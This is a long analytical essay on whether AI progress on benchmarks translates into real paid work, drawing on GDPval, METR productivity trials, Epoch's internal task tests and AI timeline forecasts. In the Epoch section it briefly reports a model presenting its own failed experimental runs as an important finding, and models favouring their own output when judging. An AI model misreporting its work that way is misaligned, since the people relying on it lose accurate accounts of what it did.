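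This is some of the best evidence for a widening gap, but it concerns only one kind of grading. If companies use AI judges to score complex work, measured progress may far exceed what clients would accept. Tests that run code or check a number are less prone to this error, but they miss other problems, as METR's maintainer study found.

### GDPval and the comparison with experts

OpenAI's GDPval covers much more ordinary office work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment customer, and another is to write a report on an insurance investigation. The tasks take people about seven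 hours each on average.

Experts compare the AI's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties. In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with about 48%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

On this standard, two equally good professionals would each score above 50%, because ties count for both. If they tied 14% of the time, each would win or tie 57% of comparisons. A score of 74% therefore means that graders preferred the AI's work to the expert's more often than not. Some of the AI work that won or tied may still have been unusable, since the expert's attempt may have been poor too.

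The trend is hard to extend with outside measurements. GDPval-AA, a third-party version, uses an AI judge to rank models against one another, but it includes no human work, so it can't provide a win rate against professionals.

### Growth compared with the ECI

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the ECI, its combined benchmark scale, had been rising about 14 points a year. At that rate, the score would have risen about 9 points in the eight months between the two RLI results, and nearly 5 points in the four months between the releases of Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

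| | Early best score | Later best score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Log-odds per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 2.5% | 15.8% | 13 | 2.0 | 0.21 |
| GDPval | 48% | 74% | 26 | 1.1 | 0.24 |

GDPval scores rose by twice as many percentage points as scores on the Remote Labor Index, but by only about half as much in log-odds. Per point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the two rose at similar rates in log-odds. On METR's tasks, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, and each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, which implies a gain of about 0.14 per ECI point. Compared with that rate, neither test suggests that progress on paid work is lagging.

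These figures can't determine γ, the ratio of real-work growth to benchmark growth. Tests differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, and a sharper test gains more log-odds for the same improvement. A sharp test of a slowly growing ability can therefore show the same gain as a blunt test of a fast-growing one. A fall in the log-odds gained per ECI point would be more informative, because it would suggest that progress on real work had begun to fall behind progress on benchmarks. On the RLI, the gain per point rose from about 0.14 before February to 0.25 afterwards, but this acceleration disappears if the better testing conditions doubled the odds of success.

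When success rates are near zero, a few projects determine the result. One more success for Manus in 2025 would have cut the RLI's measured gain by 0.16. Scale AI therefore also ranks agents by comparing their deliverables, and these rankings showed steady improvement while almost every project was still failing.

GDPval has the opposite problem. If graders would prefer the human's work in 10% of comparisons however good the AI became, the highest possible score would be 90%. On the comparisons the AI could win, the gain in log-odds would be 1.4 instead of 1.1. Progress would seem slower than it was, and increasingly so as scores approached 90%, even if the underlying gap stayed constant.

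GDPval also has a bias that could make progress look faster. More than half of its tasks involve research, and about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One of these requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that attempts it later can look up what happened.

Time horizons don't avoid these difficulties. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer, so β is about zero and METR's formula gives no usable horizon. Models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Task length doesn't predict success across tests either. In February 2026 the best models scored 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks but only 30% on the two-hour tasks of APEX-Agents, a test drawn from banking, consulting and law. We therefore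 can't convert a forecast of when AI will handle month-long software projects into one for paid work in general by dividing the hours by a fixed factor.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work it employs people to do, so it knows what it would accept. Mantell and Stewart (2026) described 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026, covering five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

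In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff graded the models' output by hand, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and their output on every task would still have needed revision. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

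Again, no model met the employee standard on any task in Hong's November round, which included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason to distrust AI judges.

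No model met the standard on any task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks once models master them, the number of tasks on which models meet the standard will stay at zero however fast AI improves. Anson Ho had also tried to automate his own job in February, with no successes. Both results were zero and the tasks were different, so comparing them doesn't measure growth.

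### Models with the same benchmark score and different gaps

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI, but Fable scored 82% on Epoch's work tasks and Astra scored 65%. If the November round had only 11 tasks, and the gap between the models' scores typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error of the average gap would be about 7.5 points. The 17-point gap is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger on other tasks.

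The October scores make the contrast sharper. Mantell and Stewart report that month's ECI scores, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report Fable 5.2's in *The Epoch Brief*.

| | ECI, October | ECI, November | Epoch's work, October | Epoch's work, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Fable 5.1, then 5.2) | 166 | 174 | 65% | 82% |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, then 6.2) | 169 | about 174 | 65% | 65% |

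If the two rounds used comparable tasks and grading, the results for Anthropic's models alone would suggest that performance on real work was improving along with benchmark scores, while the results for OpenAI's models alone would suggest that benchmark progress had no effect on real work.

A single deployment discount is therefore at best an average over models, and a study's choice of models can create or hide a difference in growth. Suppose the log-odds of success would rise by 2 over a year if the gap stayed constant. The difference between 82% and 65% is 0.9 in log-odds. If the typical model is halfway between the two, a study that ends with Fable 5.2 would estimate γ at about 1.2 and report a closing gap, while one that ends with GPT-6.2 Astra would estimate it at about 0.8 and report a widening gap.

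GPT-5 had a similar effect in METR's maintainer study, where leaving it out more than halved the shortfall in growth. GPT-5 also matters for Naam's argument, because his evidence on growth comes entirely from OpenAI. If one OpenAI model did worse on real work than expected from its benchmark scores, the gap could seem to widen for the whole industry.

However, the gap depends on both the model and the kind of work, and Anthropic's models don't always have a smaller one. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a test of professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model at launch scored only 12%. Later in November, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they considered it bad at software engineering.

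The ECI reduces each model to one number, which hides some of these differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores by field. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering. An employer who needs software would get a better forecast from the software score. Part of the apparent gap between benchmarks and real work would then turn out to be a poor match between the benchmark and the job.

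Changing a test's tasks can also make progress look faster than it is. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reported in July that models scored below 25% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks from researchers at Berkeley. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* now lists a top pass rate of 45.9%, but on a different set of 122 tasks. With so few tasks, each pass rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is too large to reliably rank the six leading models, whose rates range from 41% to 45.9%.

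### What the tests still leave out

All of these tests are tidier than the jobs they are based on. Brand and Burnham point out that in the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, the model gets one fixed set of instructions and delivers one set of results. It can't ask the client what they meant, show them a draft or respond to feedback. The RLI and GDPval also supply only the information the task needs. That is fairly realistic for a freelancer, but an employee has to find the relevant files among many others and know the company's policies. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects. Epoch's test goes further and gives models roughly the context a new employee would have, but no colleagues to consult. If missing context is slowing progress on real work, these tests will mostly not show it.

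The tests also differ in whether they measure the quality of the output or its acceptance. GDPval measures relative quality, while Epoch's percentages measure how fully the work meets an absolute standard. The RLI measures acceptance, but the decision is made by reviewers imagining a client rather than by a client who has to pay. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about what makes graders think like customers instead of reacting to superficial features.

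Quality and acceptance can grow at very different rates. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, a client insists on all of them, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Requirements met | Chance that the client accepts the work |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements are not independent, so the rise would be less extreme. But acceptance could still stay near zero through years of steady improvement and then climb quickly, so the gap would appear to widen and then close. On Agents' Last Exam, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has an average score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of tasks.

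Work that fails an acceptance test can still save time if a person can fix it quickly. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring usefulness as the change in what people can achieve with an AI system over time, instead of judging its output alone. None of these tests measures that change or records how long repairs take, though METR's smaller study of August 2025 did record repair time.

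## Productivity trials and estimates of faster research

Researchers can measure what AI adds to people's work by having the same people do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind from February to June 2025. It included 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025).

### A slowdown in early 2025

The developers worked on their own projects and described each task before starting it. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so a difference in average time can be attributed to AI.

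Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The trial showed a large gap in level, because models of the time could already do many software tasks that took METR's contractors an hour, yet they slowed down people who knew their own code well. It also showed that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason for caution about all the later estimates that rely on self-reports.

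### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
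| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

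If developers keep a small share of their work out of a trial, the trial can miss much of AI's benefit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on four-fifths of a developer's work and 75% on the remaining fifth. It saves 23% overall, but if the developer submits only the first kind of task, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Other problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, which the time spent doesn't capture.

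*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, tried to account for the tasks that developers were unwilling to submit. Its estimates ranged from a 5% to a 25% speed-up, depending on the context, compared with about 6% in METR's overall data. An adjustment that deliberately favoured high values gave 20%. That speed-up is still modest, but any such adjustment has to be based on the tasks that developers did submit.

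### How much two dates can show

The 16 original developers took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it, and the 10 who returned later took 0.82 times as long, so the effect of AI on speed improved by a factor of 1.45. If we treat the two results as independent and their intervals as 95% intervals, the change is about 2.3 standard errors, and the 95% interval for the factor is 1.05 to 2.0. The change is probably real, though the two results don't cover the same set of developers.

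METR's *Progress Report* (2026) likewise concludes that the newer models materially speed developers up. But METR calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the speedup, and I see no way to derive a useful growth rate from that data.

Benchmark horizons roughly triple in seven months at the pace METR measured for models since 2023. Hours saved and task length are different quantities, so comparing this tripling with a 1.45-fold gain in speed doesn't give a γ of about a third.

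The bias also grows over time, because more people refuse to give up AI as it becomes more useful, and METR expects the effect to get worse. Repeated trials of this design could therefore show the benefit levelling off while it is still growing.

### Two models on the same task

A newer design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

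This comes closer to measuring growth than the earlier two trials did, because the task is fixed and only the model changes. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and Fable 5 was available by July. Time horizons would grow about 2.6-fold over those five months if they followed METR's current benchmark trend.

The 1.8 is hard to interpret on its own, though. If the Opus 4.6 group had made almost no progress in its last three hours, even a slightly better model could have matched its final result in about half the time. The task is also very well defined, because it can be scored with a clock. Running the same comparison with several generations of models, on work that experts have to judge, would be much more informative about the gap.

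### Why transcripts give higher figures

Companies can estimate time savings more cheaply from records of what people did with AI. In a February note, METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent, counting every ten-minute window that contained at least one typed message.

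The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across staff members. The person with the largest savings ran, on average, more than two main agents at once, while the others mostly ran one. Developers in METR's trials worked on one issue at a time, so the trials may not have measured some of the benefit of running several agents at once.

METR nevertheless treats the figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff had become. People use AI where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out everything else they do. Some of the work was also worth less than its estimated time would imply. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, about three and a half would not have been made without AI, and these accounted for 47% of the estimated time. The judge also usually gave longer times than people did when METR checked it against 34 human estimates. When several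 staff members estimated their own savings, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts.

All the transcripts come from one month, so they can't show whether the savings are growing. Over a longer period, the measured savings would rise faster than the value of the work, because people will ask agents for more things that are merely nice to have as agents get cheaper and better.

Counts of output, including OpenAI's figures for code and experiments, have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Surveys are no more reliable than these counts. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and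 the way it framed the questions. METR's own survey that month (METR, 2026) asked separately about speed and value, meaning what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

### Half a job done ten times faster

Even a perfect measure of productivity would not rise in proportion to AI capability. For example, a job might need five hours of coding and five hours of other work. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the job takes 5.5 hours instead of 10, a 1.8-fold speedup. If a later model makes the coding a hundred times faster, the job takes 5.05 hours. That further tenfold increase in coding speed raises output by only 9%, and faster coding alone can never more than double output compared with working without AI.

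The example assumes that every job needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. People can often rearrange their work, for instance by running many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. In July, METR (2026) used a standard formula from economics to allow for this:

U = [s·g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the overall speed-up, s is the share of time that went on coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. At zero, it can't do so at all. With s at one half, the formula gives:

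| Speed-up in coding | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 50.5 |

For σ = 1, the formula has to be replaced by its limit, g^s. The value of σ hardly matters while the speed-up in coding is small, but at a hundredfold speed-up, output could have doubled or grown fiftyfold, depending on σ. METR doesn't know the right value for AI research and tried a range.

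Output can also grow in bursts. If AI does half of the original job ten times faster, the whole job gets done 1.8 times as fast. Once AI learns to provide the same tenfold speed-up on 90% of the job, the overall speed-up jumps to 5.3 times.

Using a weak model can take more time than it saves. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and trying it with AI first takes half an hour, including checking the result. If the AI succeeds 10% of the time, the task takes 138 minutes on average, 15% longer than by hand. If it succeeds 40% of the time, the average is 102 minutes, 15% shorter than by hand. Something like this may explain the change between METR's two trials.

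Slow productivity growth is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because bottlenecks would cause it even if AI were improving on every kind of real task as fast as on benchmarks. Whether the cause is bottlenecks or a widening gap may not matter much to an employer who cares only about output.

### Faster research at Anthropic

The effect of AI on the speed of work has been studied most closely in AI research. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of new models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

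METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

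The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's estimates of how much faster it has risen since October 2025 depend on the analysis:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase could come from an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025, but the unreleased models suggest that growth has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth, but that this reading is hard to defend given the internal models.

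METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas.

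Readers can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which both bear directly on how useful AI is in research.

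### From faster progress back to useful work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, because progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total pace. The range widens to 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

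Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then have sped up 4-fold to 9-fold. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates perhaps 10-fold, close to the 12-fold average in informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, partly because it depends on the assumed exponent. If algorithmic progress rose with labour to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the 4-fold to 9-fold range would shrink to about 2.7-fold to 4.8-fold. The polls are also imprecise evidence, since METR's developers badly misjudged their own speed in 2025. A rise from METR's 18% time saving to a 10-fold speed-up within a year would nearly match the growth in benchmark horizons, but the first figure comes from open-source developers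 and the second is inferred for researchers with unreleased models.

Still, training better models is real work that requires a lot of judgement, and an acceleration caused by AI would be hard to explain if AI were useful only on tests. This is the best argument in METR's assessment against a widening gap.

But research output is measured mostly in benchmark scores. Suppose the gap was constant until October 2025, and all the added progress since then has been on tasks that a program can check. Benchmark capability would be growing twice as fast as before and real-world capability no faster, so γ would have fallen to 0.5. AECI would accelerate just as much as if γ were still 1. AI could even have caused this by making checkable training tasks easier to build while doing little for the rest.

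Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also says it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work. Estimates of algorithmic progress might help if they measure how much less compute a training run needs to reach the same result, because that saving doesn't depend on how closely benchmarks resemble jobs. METR has seen Anthropic's estimates, but they are not public.

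## What each answer does to forecasts

Without such data, forecasters have to assume something about the gap. Many assume there is none and extend the benchmark trend to predict when AI will be able to do real-world work.

The following example is only an illustration. Suppose the best systems had a 50% horizon of one work week (40 hours) on benchmarks in November 2026. The dates on which they reach one work month (167 hours) and one work year (2,000 hours) on real work depend on the gap:

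| Assumption about real work | One work month | One work year |
|---|---|---|
| No discount, doubling every 3.6 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Constant tenfold discount, doubling every 3.6 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Tenfold discount today, doubling every 7.2 months | Early 2030 | Spring 2032 |

The tenfold discount delays every target by 12 months. Halving the growth rate delays the work-month target by another 19 months and the work-year target by another 32, because each doubling takes twice as long.

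A milder slowdown matters much less. METR's maintainer study implied a γ of roughly 0.8 in log-odds, and at that value slower growth delays the work-month forecast by only five months and the work-year forecast by eight. It would add a longer delay than the discount only for projects longer than about 20 work years. Kwa's view that the growth rate matters most is therefore right only for large errors in growth or very distant targets.

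Two mistakes can also cancel. A forecaster who applied METR's seven-month doubling time to real work in 2025 would have badly underestimated how fast benchmark horizons were about to grow. If γ is 0.5, the forecaster would also have been wrong to assume that real-work horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons. But in that case real-work horizons now double every 7.2 months, so the forecast of real-world growth was almost right.

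Surveys of AI researchers give a far longer delay. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and they attribute the difference to deployment. But the second question, as the AI Futures Project quotes it, was about when all occupations become "fully automatable", which is also about capability. Because the two questions are so similar, the 69-year difference between the answers is a poor guide to the size of the gap between benchmarks and real work.

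### Where the AI Futures Model allows for the gap

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, published the *AI Futures Model* in 2025. The model starts from METR's trend and predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The forecaster guesses what time horizon such an AI would need. The model then calculates how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) that horizon requires, and simulates how fast effective compute will grow.

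The gap affects forecasts mainly through the required horizon. If real coding is harder than METR's tasks, forecasters require a longer horizon on those tasks. The original AI 2027 *Timelines Forecast* also took this approach, estimating the horizon and reliability a superhuman coder would need on METR's suite. That requirement is very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, wondered whether a one-month 80% horizon would be enough or whether a 100-year one would be needed. Those are about ten doublings apart, or three years at the current pace.

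A required horizon accounts for a widening gap only if the forecaster uses the discount expected on the day of automation instead of today's. Suppose replacing the coders takes a real-work horizon of one work year. With the constant tenfold discount from the example above, the required benchmark horizon is ten work years. With a γ of 0.5, it is 5,000 work years, because the benchmark horizon has to grow 250,000-fold for the real-work horizon to grow 500-fold.

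In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one and shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Under plain exponential growth, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by six or seven months.

Another parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, and with a value below 1 each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. The AI Futures Project prefers a value below 1 because it expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks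 of every length, which would never happen with steady exponential growth.

According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this parameter can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching to purely exponential growth in horizons delayed the arrival by five years, to 2034. If horizons kept doubling about every four months, it was delayed only to 2030.

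The same parameter changes how much delay a widening gap causes. In the illustration, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a γ of 0.5 delays both the work month and the work year by about nine months, instead of 19 and 32 months respectively. Benchmark horizons grow so fast that even a horizon growing at half their rate soon passes any target. Someone who expects exponential growth therefore has much more reason to worry about the gap. The real model applies the factor to effective compute, not directly to time.

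Cotra suggests that doublings may get easier because very long projects tend to break down into shorter ones. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, AI managers might divide projects of any size among AI workers. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. It would also work worst where people keep much of the context in their heads, and this unwritten context is one of the suspected causes of the gap.

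Thomas Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the difficulty parameter, so the simpler model in his METR note leaves them out. In that model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, depends on effective compute, E:

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v(ln E − ln E_half)))

E_half, the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, sets the level. The slope, v, determines how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. Under Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 73% automation would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 99% would take from about a thousand to more than 200 million times as much.

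Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. That date is more sensitive to the slope than to the share of tasks AI could already automate in January 2026, so this model also depends more on growth than on level. A constant correction for the gap between real and benchmark horizons would change only E_half, while a correction that grows over time would lower v.

### From horizons to usefulness

By August the AI Futures Project was relying less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

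Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

This method starts from usefulness, so it needs no deployment discount. But usefulness is hard to measure. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* draws partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and Kokotajlo took 1.04 from METR's second developer trial as a rough lower bound. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would add almost two years to the forecast, even with the same doubling time.

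The project also uses revenue, which Todd favours as the hardest measure to game in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. If AI were falling further behind its benchmark scores in real work, each ECI point should bring a smaller percentage rise in revenue. The steady rate is therefore mild evidence for a constant gap, though revenue also grows when more customers buy the same ability.

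### What earlier forecasts got wrong

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, this looked far too low. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February and solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, one working week, matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast and is well below the March guess.

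Cotra's forecast underestimated benchmark growth. Going from Opus 4.5's five hours to 24 hours in 13 months requires a doubling time of nearly six months, and the actual doubling time was shorter. The forecast would have been just as wrong if AI had made no progress on real work, so its failure isn't evidence about whether the gap is widening.

AI 2027 made predictions of both kinds. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent in the course of 2027. This was faster than its authors' median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events:

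| Measure | Kind | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | Benchmark | 85% | 74.5% |
| 80% coding horizon | Benchmark | Central path of the original model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Real world | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Speed-up of AI research | Real world | | Behind |

The horizon result is worse when compared with the curve that the scenario originally displayed, which contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on that curve.

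The research speed-up was behind the scenario mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated its level in early 2025. They estimated that the speed-up at the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's start. This error in level amounts to a delay of several months. Naam's comparison with AI 2027, based on the companies' internal horizons, implies a far larger shortfall.

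Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of AI 2027's pace in February 2026 and 75% in July. A single pace figure mixes errors in level with errors in growth. If reality runs a fixed three months behind a scenario, its pace is 75% after one year and 88% after two, even though progress has not sped up relative to the scenario. A constant delay of three to four months since April 2025 would produce roughly the February and July figures. A real acceleration could also produce them, and the mix of predictions that had come due changed between the two dates.

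### The November 2026 update

Lifland and Kokotajlo's next forecast moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

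METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason. The group took METR's estimates that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of AI 2027. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

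The group then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates were later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than was typical of the simulations that matched only the November figure. Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The latest date came from extrapolating staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up.

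These forecasts depend heavily on the 1.7 figure. When METR included models from all developers, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. Crediting AI with 80% of that increase gives about 1.3, which, according to Mowshowitz, is the top of the range the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. With that figure, the update would have been much smaller.

Unlike Cotra, the AI Futures Project had mainly misjudged how useful AI would be in a real job, but that job was AI research. The published evidence for the acceleration comes largely from a benchmark index. That evidence supports the forecast for AI researchers better than the one for all white-collar work.

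### When AI speeds up AI research

In the three-date example, the benchmark trend is fixed and the gap affects only real work. This stops being true once AI speeds up AI research, because how fast benchmark scores rise then depends partly on how useful AI is in real research work.

Suppose benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months until AI's real-work horizon in AI research reaches one work month, and every 1.8 months after that. The faster growth starts in mid-2028 with a constant tenfold discount and in early 2030 with a γ of 0.5. By the end of 2029, benchmark horizons would be about 30 times as long with the constant discount as with the γ of 0.5. A forecaster who wrongly assumed a constant gap would therefore overestimate benchmark horizons as well as real-work horizons.

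Here, even a constant discount lowers the level of progress and also delays its acceleration. Without the discount, benchmark growth would have sped up in mid-2027.

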